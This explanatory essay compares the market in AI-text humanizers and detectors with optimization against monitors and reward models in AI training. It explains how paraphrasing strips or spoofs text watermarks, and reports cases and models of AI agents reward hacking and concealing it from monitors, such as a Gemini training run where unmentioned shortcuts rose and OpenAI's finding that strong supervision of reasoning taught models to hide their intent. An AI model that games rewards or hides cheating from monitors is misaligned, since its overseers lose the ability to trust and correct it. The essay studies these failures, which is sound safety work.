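The market so far supports Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that humanized text remains different from human text. It also shows that the difference protects nobody until a detector maker finds it. A detector that someone could build in principle is of little use to a student facing an accusation this term, or to a university relying on this month's version of a detector.

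### Which human writing?

In both arguments, "human writing" is a single distribution, which gives every possible text a fixed probability. Schnell objects that no such distribution exists. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language write very differently, and AI text varies with the model and the prompt. A general-purpose detector has to work for all of these writers, models and prompts, including the writers whose prose is closest to some model's.

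Schnell gives two examples with opposite results. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers and found an average false positive rate of 61.3%. The rate fell to 11.6% after they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, so AI editing made the essays look more human to the detectors. Another team built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a US graduate admissions test. They separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and the team found no disadvantage for non-native speakers. The second team trained and tested its detectors on one standardized kind of writing, while Liang and colleagues tested general detectors on a group of writers whose work those detectors handled badly.

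AI-assisted writing doesn't fit clearly into either class. If a university counts a student's essay as human after a chatbot has polished every sentence, its "human" class includes wording that came from a model. The total variation distance (TV) between the two classes is then smaller even before anyone uses a humanizer, and the highest achievable detection rate may be lower. Counting the same essay as AI-written would change the detection problem and its limit.

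### Watermarks

A watermark makes AI text easier to tell apart from human text for anyone who has the key, without changing how the text looks to anyone else.

Early watermarks split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, based on the preceding text, and made the model favor green ones. Suppose half of all words are green each time. An unmarked text of 200 words then has about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, a marked text has about 140, which would almost never happen by chance. If a rewrite leaves the pattern intact at only a quarter of the positions, the count drops to about 110, which about 9% of unmarked texts would also reach.

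Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the model normally uses a random number to choose between words like "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a key and the last few words determine the choice instead. The detector checks whether a text's words match the choices the key would have produced. It has few choices to check in short texts, or in facts and code where only one word is right.

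Paraphrasing removes most of this evidence. Masrour and colleagues generated 1,000 texts of 200 tokens with a SynthID watermark and paraphrased them with DIPPER. At a 5% false positive rate (FPR), detection fell from 87.6% to 5.4%, barely above the rate at which the detector flags unmarked text. At a 1% FPR, it fell from 66.5% to 1.5%. They used a small 2-billion-parameter model and a research paraphraser, so a commercial humanizer might do better or worse.

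Sadasivan and colleagues found a similar drop with a green-word watermark on passages of about 300 tokens. Repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate. Human raters gave 77% of the paraphrases high marks for keeping the content.

Detection of OpenAI's newer watermark, textGrain, also depends on text length. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's own tests at a 1% false positive rate. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%, and a humanizer that rewrites whole sentences will often change more than that. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

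Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. It adds that whether completely rewritten text is still AI-generated is debatable. That is fair if a person rewrote the text, but text rewritten by a humanizer is still AI-generated, because AI chose every word of both versions.

Some humanizers could add a watermark themselves, because many run on other companies' models. Anthropic watermarks text from its new models even when another company's product uses them, so a humanizer built on one of those models would add Claude's watermark to its output. The seller could avoid this by using a model that adds no watermark.

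Watermarks don't solve the problem of AI-assisted writing either. Stan (2026) warns in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the mark can flag text that Claude only proofread. Anthropic replies that correcting a few commas may leave too little of a mark to detect, but concedes that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude translates a person's writing, the translation carries the full mark because Claude chose every word.

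A watermark can also implicate the wrong party. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn a watermark's pattern by querying the model many times, then write text that the detector attributes to the model. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, explains that if a mark survives editing, someone can change what a text says and leave the mark in place, making the provider appear responsible for the new content. By contrast, a digital signature in a file's metadata is very hard to forge but easy to remove.

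### Looking up stored outputs

A provider can also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies for a passage with nearly the same meaning as the text being checked. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defense against their own paraphraser. The search doesn't depend on style, so it can still find a match when a humanizer changes the wording but preserves the content, as its customers want.

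Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing cut this method's accuracy from 100% to below 60%, though the watermark did much worse under the same kind of attack. But storing users' conversations raises serious privacy concerns, and a search covers only text from providers that take part. An honest answer to a common essay question might also resemble something in the database.

### What the rules require at the end of 2026

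Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can identify it as AI-generated. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable as far as is technically feasible. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the EU market on or after that date. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that an amending regulation gave older systems until 2 December, so the transition period has now ended.

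A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply, and Anthropic counts around 190 signatories. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code calls for a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. One of the code's co-chairs, cited in Uuk's *The Watermarking Era* (2026), says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The code makes stored-output lookup optional, and the law firm PLMJ notes that lookup alone doesn't satisfy Article 50.

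The Act exempts AI that only assists with editing. Puccetti points out that the Act doesn't define "assistive", so it leaves open the same question about polished essays that universities disagree on.

Providers have applied the rules differently. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises watermarks worldwide for models launched since 2 August, and later for older ones. In October, OpenAI began adding them to eligible ChatGPT text in the EU, but customers who build products on its models have to switch them on. A humanizer running on an OpenAI model could therefore leave the watermark off. California requires large providers to mark images, video and audio but not text, according to CEPA, a policy institute.

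Under the code, detection tools should in principle be free, but universities can't yet rely on them. OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations, and Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer one. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that a user doesn't have to try each one. Even then, finding no watermark will be weak evidence that a person wrote an essay, because the text may have come from an unmarked model or gone through a humanizer.

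## What does the market show about classifiers used to monitor or train AI?

AI developers also use classifiers on their own models. A monitor reads what a model does or writes and flags signs of misbehavior, such as cheating on a programming task. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts how much a person would like a new one. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores higher. The scores from monitors and reward models are proxies, as a detector's score is.

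| Humanizer market | AI development |
|---|---|
| Detector | Monitor or reward model |
| Humanizer, and the seller who tunes it | Training process that changes the model |
| Detector score | Proxy, such as a monitor's score or a predicted preference |
| Authorship and text quality | Good behavior and useful answers |
| Detector update | Retraining the monitor or reward model |
| Detector that the seller can't query | Monitor that developers keep out of training |

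### How over-optimization works

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can raise a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models and checked how the gold score changed.

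One way to optimize is best-of-n selection, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by KL divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

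R = d × (a − b × d).

Here, a determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and b determines how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. The table uses the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers generated (n) | KL | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

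The true reward peaks at d = 2 and is back to its starting value at d = 4. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

Noise in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose half the variation in a proxy score reflects real quality and the other half is random error. Under the simplest assumptions, each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of real quality, so quality never falls. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the optimization must also have produced answers that the small models scored wrongly in a more systematic way.

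Larger reward models, and those with more training data, withstood more optimization pressure. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The language model's size mattered less. Versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself in many small steps, followed a slightly different formula, d × (a − b × log d). It also used far more KL to get the same improvement, so KL can't be used to compare pressure between methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

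More recent work asks how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimization has nothing left to gain and risks over-optimizing. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8. A thousand times as much data therefore supports only twice the KL, and raises the best possible gain by about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

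### Do humanizers show the same curve?

Published data don't show how detection changes as a humanizer is optimized harder against a detector. Measuring that would require testing the same humanizer at several known levels of optimization. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* compares texts before and after one tool. Masrour and colleagues tuned one humanizer against their detector once. Wang and colleagues compared 11 commercial tools, but nobody outside the companies knows how hard each seller optimized, so the tools can't be ranked by how much they were optimized.

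In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, part of the early rise in proxy score came from better answers. When a humanizer raises a text's "human" score, none of the rise comes from a person having written more of the text, however high the score goes.

Light rewriting might improve text by removing stock phrases that annoy readers, while heavier rewriting might damage the meaning. The fluency ratings from Masrour and colleagues show no sign of the initial improvement. Even for the best tools, GPT-4o preferred the original to the rewrite about three times in four. If light rewriting does improve quality, either those tools rewrote too heavily to show it, or GPT-4o's ratings missed the improvement.

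The best-of-n formula roughly estimates how much pressure selection alone can apply. A student who tries five rewrites and submits the one with the best score reaches d = 0.9. A company that generates 10,000 rewrites of one text and keeps the best reaches d = 2.9. On the illustrative curve, 0.9 is before the peak and 2.9 is past it, but the real peak for a humanizer could be at any d. A company that repeatedly generates rewrites and trains on the best ones can reach a much higher d.

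### Google's accidental penalty

Google has published an example from AI training in which a problem remained even as the sign of it faded. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and a monitor can read that text for evidence of misbehavior. One kind of misbehavior is a shortcut, or reward hack, which earns the reward without doing the intended task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning.

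Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

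If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned 89 and didn't mention 11. At the end it would have taken 126, mentioned 80 and not mentioned 46, about four times as many as at the start. Someone who tracked only the frequency of hacking words would have seen a 61% drop and might have thought the problem was mostly solved.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts, which may have come from the ordinary reward for completing tasks.

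A humanizer similarly removes signs of AI writing but cannot change the fact that AI wrote the text. Training, however, can change what a model does, so the penalty could have reduced the shortcuts themselves. In this run, they became more common instead.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made mistakes similar to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the incidents at Anthropic ("CoT", or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning). OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, but its analyses showed no clear sign that this had made the reasoning harder to monitor.

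The amount of optimization pressure probably matters. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI found that strong supervision of a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. With lighter pressure, the same kind of training made the agents more capable and better behaved. This pattern is closer to the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured than any humanizer result is.

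### When does concealment pay?

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a mathematical model to work out when a penalty stops an AI agent from cheating and when it makes the agent conceal the cheating. A successful cheat earns a reward of 1, and a cheat that the monitor catches earns nothing. Cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. With p(open) and p(hidden) for the monitor's chances of catching open and concealed cheating, concealment pays more than open cheating if

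p(open) − p(hidden) > c.

On a task that the agent can't do honestly, the penalty stops the cheating only if

p(hidden) > 1 − c − k.

When cheating and concealment are both cheap, the monitor has to catch nearly all concealed cheating.

The same arithmetic applies to a student who would otherwise hand in nothing. Suppose a passing essay is worth 1, and that generating it and humanizing it each cost 0.05. Pangram 3.2 caught 97% of the older abstracts that AI had written from scratch, but none after they were humanized. At those rates, humanizing would raise the student's chance of success from 3% to 100%. If an updated detector caught 87% of humanized text, humanizing would still raise the chance from 3% to 13%, so a student who had decided to cheat would still want to do it. The detector would have to catch more than 90% of humanized text before cheating cost more, on average, than it was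 worth.

A punishment beyond the lost grade lowers that requirement, but Hochberg shows that such a punishment deters concealed cheating only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. Pangram flagged lightly edited abstracts far more often than humanized ones, so if a university permits light editing, a harsher punishment could make humanizing look like the safer choice.

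The penalty works better on tasks the agent expects to be able to do. In one of Hochberg's examples, the agent works honestly if it estimates less than an 8% chance that the task is impossible, and cheats and conceals it if the estimate is higher. Two other measures don't always favor concealment. One is to remove the reward for cheating whether or not a monitor catches it, as a university does when it moves an essay into the classroom. The other is to reward the agent for honestly reporting that it can't do the task.

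These results depend on assumed payoffs, and nobody has measured the equivalent payoffs in a real training run. Hochberg's model does explain why a fix can look successful for a while, since concealed cheating may be rare when the penalty begins and take time to spread. Pangram's reported detection rate for humanized text also fell sharply within six months of a strong result, though a harder test set may explain some of the drop.

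### Does pressure make a classifier useless?

One interpretation of the market is that a classifier stops being informative once somebody optimizes against it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a theoretical argument that this also happens with AI agents. If breaking a safety rule earns more reward on average than following it, even after penalties for getting caught, training favors agents that treat the rule as an obstacle. More training can then make an agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. Baum argues that improving the monitor only leads to new ways of evading it, and that even one successful evasion may be unacceptable if the agents can cause major harm.

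The abstracts study shows that a classifier can fail completely on humanized text. If AI wrote half of a batch of abstracts from scratch and people wrote the rest, Pangram's results on the older abstracts imply a 2.5% chance that AI wrote an abstract it passes. If someone humanizes the AI half, that chance rises to 50%, the same as before anyone ran the detector.

The few flags that Pangram still raised on humanized AI text were better evidence than its passes, because it had flagged none of the older human originals. Optimization had mainly made a pass uninformative. This is a problem for safety monitoring, where a developer relies on the absence of a flag to decide that an action can go ahead.

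But pressure doesn't always have this effect. The detectors on the October 2026 leaderboard recognized most of Undetectable AI's output as AI, even though the company had been selling detector evasion for more than three years. Scores can also contain information that a fixed threshold doesn't use. Lowering the DAMAGE baseline's threshold, for example, caught most of the humanized essays it had missed.

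The market evidence best supports the narrower claim that a fixed classifier is likely to fail against someone who can query it many times. The simulated contest run by Ren and colleagues also supports it.

### Can retraining and secrecy keep it useful?

The more hopeful interpretation is that a classifier stays useful as long as its makers retrain it on whatever gets past it and hide its score from whoever is optimizing against it.

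*The Most Forbidden Technique* argues for the second condition in AI training. Developers read a model's reasoning to find out whether it is misbehaving. Training on what they find teaches the model to obscure its reasoning, so they lose this information when they need it most.

Keeping a monitor's score out of the reward doesn't fully prevent optimization against the monitor. Hochberg points out that choosing which version of a model to release is also a form of selection, and gives the example of Meta testing 27 variants on a public chatbot leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If a developer trains ten models without using a monitor's score and then releases the one the monitor flags least, that is best-of-10 selection against the monitor. Hochberg therefore proposes an independent monitor that isn't used to train models or choose between versions. If the training monitor's flags fall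 but the independent monitor's don't, the model may have learned to hide its cheating.

OpenAI already follows part of this advice. According to Hochberg, when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, the sample keeps its reward and stays in training. The drawback is that the developer gives up a way to correct the behavior it has just found.

Retraining has been tested much more than secrecy in this market. It raised detection rates in the DAMAGE experiments and, by Pangram's account, in the company's commercial detectors. But retraining can also increase false positives, and the gains last only until humanizer sellers find another way to evade detection.

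The formula from Aouad and colleagues leaves out an advantage of retraining. Their proof assumes that someone chose the comparisons without knowing where they would matter. A detector maker who buys a humanizer's output can choose examples that the current detector gets wrong, and each one may improve the detector much more than another random text would. A small amount of humanized text was enough to improve DAMAGE.

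The effect of keeping a classifier's scores secret is harder to judge because nearly all commercial detector companies sell scores to anyone. Turnitin's restricted access may have slowed Humanize AI down, but Moorhouse and Jia found a trade in detector reports, which suggests that customers can get around such restrictions.

Jev, the decision model that Wang and colleagues tried as a detector, may be the closest thing to an independent monitor. Humanizer sellers had little reason to tune their tools against it, because nobody markets it as a detector. It rated WriteHuman's output as probably AI when the commercial detectors had not, as one would expect if optimizing against some classifiers leaves others informative. But Jev also wrongly flagged many human passages in the federal test, so part of its success may come from a tendency to label text as AI.

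A second classifier is also useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. GPTZero caught under 3% of the humanized abstracts that got past Pangram. If Undetectable AI tuned its tool only against Pangram, this result seriously weakens the case for relying on a secret monitor. But only the company knows whether it also tuned against GPTZero, and if it did, the result isn't evidence about secrecy either way.

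Keeping a monitor secret can also become less effective with repeated use. If developers check an independent monitor after every training run, change the training whenever it raises too many flags, and stop when the flags go away, they have selected a training method that produces a good score, even though they never used the score as a reward. The students who buy several reports and edit between them are doing much the same thing, with fewer attempts.

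### How training differs from the market

Humanizer sellers get slower and noisier feedback than a training process does. They pay for each check, may not know which detector their customers will face, and sometimes learn of a failure from an angry review. A developer can score every output in a training run automatically. Hochberg adds that reinforcement learning moves a model in the direction that raises its expected reward, while natural selection can act only after a useful mutation occurs. Concealment could therefore develop faster in training than in the market, and humanizer results may understate the danger of including a monitor's score in the reward.

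Humanizer sellers make more independent attempts to evade classifiers than a developer training one model does, although a single training run does try many variations of behavior. With dozens of sellers, one may find a weakness that the others missed, and customers can move to that tool. A university may also receive text from many humanizers, some of which fail to evade its detector, but if the one model a company deploys has learned to evade its monitor, every copy of that model has too.

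AI developers also have much more control than detector makers. A developer can see how the model was trained, stop the run, go back to an earlier version, or take the monitor out of the reward, while Pangram can't order a humanizer company to stop. In this respect, the market probably makes defense look harder than it is for an AI developer willing to use those powers.

A humanizer edits existing text, but training changes the model that writes future text. Training can therefore turn out better than humanizing, because the model may actually stop cheating, or worse, because a model that learns to conceal cheating on one kind of task may also conceal it on others.

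Training can also change the internal signals that some monitors rely on. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. If developers train the model against a probe, that activity may change until the probe no longer detects the problem. In an analysis of 266 published training runs, Hochberg found that scoring the outputs with a frozen copy of the internal representations revealed some problems that the trained model's own probe scores missed. Other failures showed up only in checks of behavior. Text detectors don't have this problem because a humanizer can't alter the network that the detector runs on.

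Customers often choose a humanizer by its score on a free detector, so much of the market's effort may go into beating detectors that no university uses. If so, tests against the detectors universities do use understate what the same effort could achieve against a known target. In AI training, the optimization pressure is concentrated on the classifier that developers put in the reward.

Many customers also tolerate clumsy prose or a changed date, so a tool that damages the text to evade detection can still sell. An AI agent usually has to complete its task, or appear to, to earn its reward. If concealing something makes the work worse, that requirement discourages concealment. In Hochberg's terms, c is larger, and concealment would spread less readily in training than the market suggests.

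Finally, sellers of evasion tools try to beat detectors on purpose, whereas training favors concealment only where misbehavior would otherwise raise the reward and the monitor penalizes it. On tasks where honest work gets the highest reward, adding a monitor to the reward may create no pressure to evade it.

No single correction for these differences would turn one detector's 97% miss rate into the probability that an AI model will evade its monitor. The market is more useful as evidence of what can go wrong. For example, a passing result can lose its meaning, or a backup classifier can share the weaknesses of the first.

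### Why the market isn't a strict natural experiment

In a strict natural experiment, something outside the participants' control divides them in a way that is close to random. John Snow's cholera study worked because which water company supplied a house had little to do with the residents' other risks of cholera.

Humanizer companies choose which detectors to work against, and detector makers choose which humanizers to train on. Both choices depend on evasion rates, which are also what researchers want to explain. A humanizer that evades detectors well attracts customers, and its popularity makes it a target for the next detector update. If its evasion rate then falls, researchers who look at a single month could conclude that popular tools are bad at evasion, even though those tools became popular because they were good at it.

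Humanizers also affect one another's results. When Pangram trains on one company's rewrites, it may get better at catching everyone else's, so one humanizer's results depend on what happened to its competitors. Snow's comparison would have been much harder to interpret if an outbreak among one company's customers had led the other to change its water. Results from brands that share an engine aren't independent either.

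Nobody has measured how hard humanizer sellers optimize against detectors. To link that effort to evasion, a researcher would need to know how many rewrites each seller tested, against which detectors, and how the seller used the results. Subscription price and company age are poor substitutes for this information. Other changes also make comparisons over time harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month that Turnitin added bypasser detection, so essays from before and after that update may differ in which AI model wrote them as well as in how Turnitin scored them.

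Leaderboards may also make humanizers look more successful than they generally are, because sellers whose products stopped working may have closed or changed their names. Companies that sell detectors or humanizers publish many of the tests, and they can leave out unfavorable results.

Some comparisons within the market come closer to Snow's. Leaderboards test humanizers on the same source texts, which makes their results easier to compare, but the companies may still have built or tuned their tools differently. Turnitin's updates affect every humanizer on the same day, and the sellers don't choose the date. Scoring one set of saved rewrites just before and just after an update would isolate the new detector's effect on those texts. It wouldn't show how the sellers responded, and Turnitin may have picked the date because evasion was already rising.
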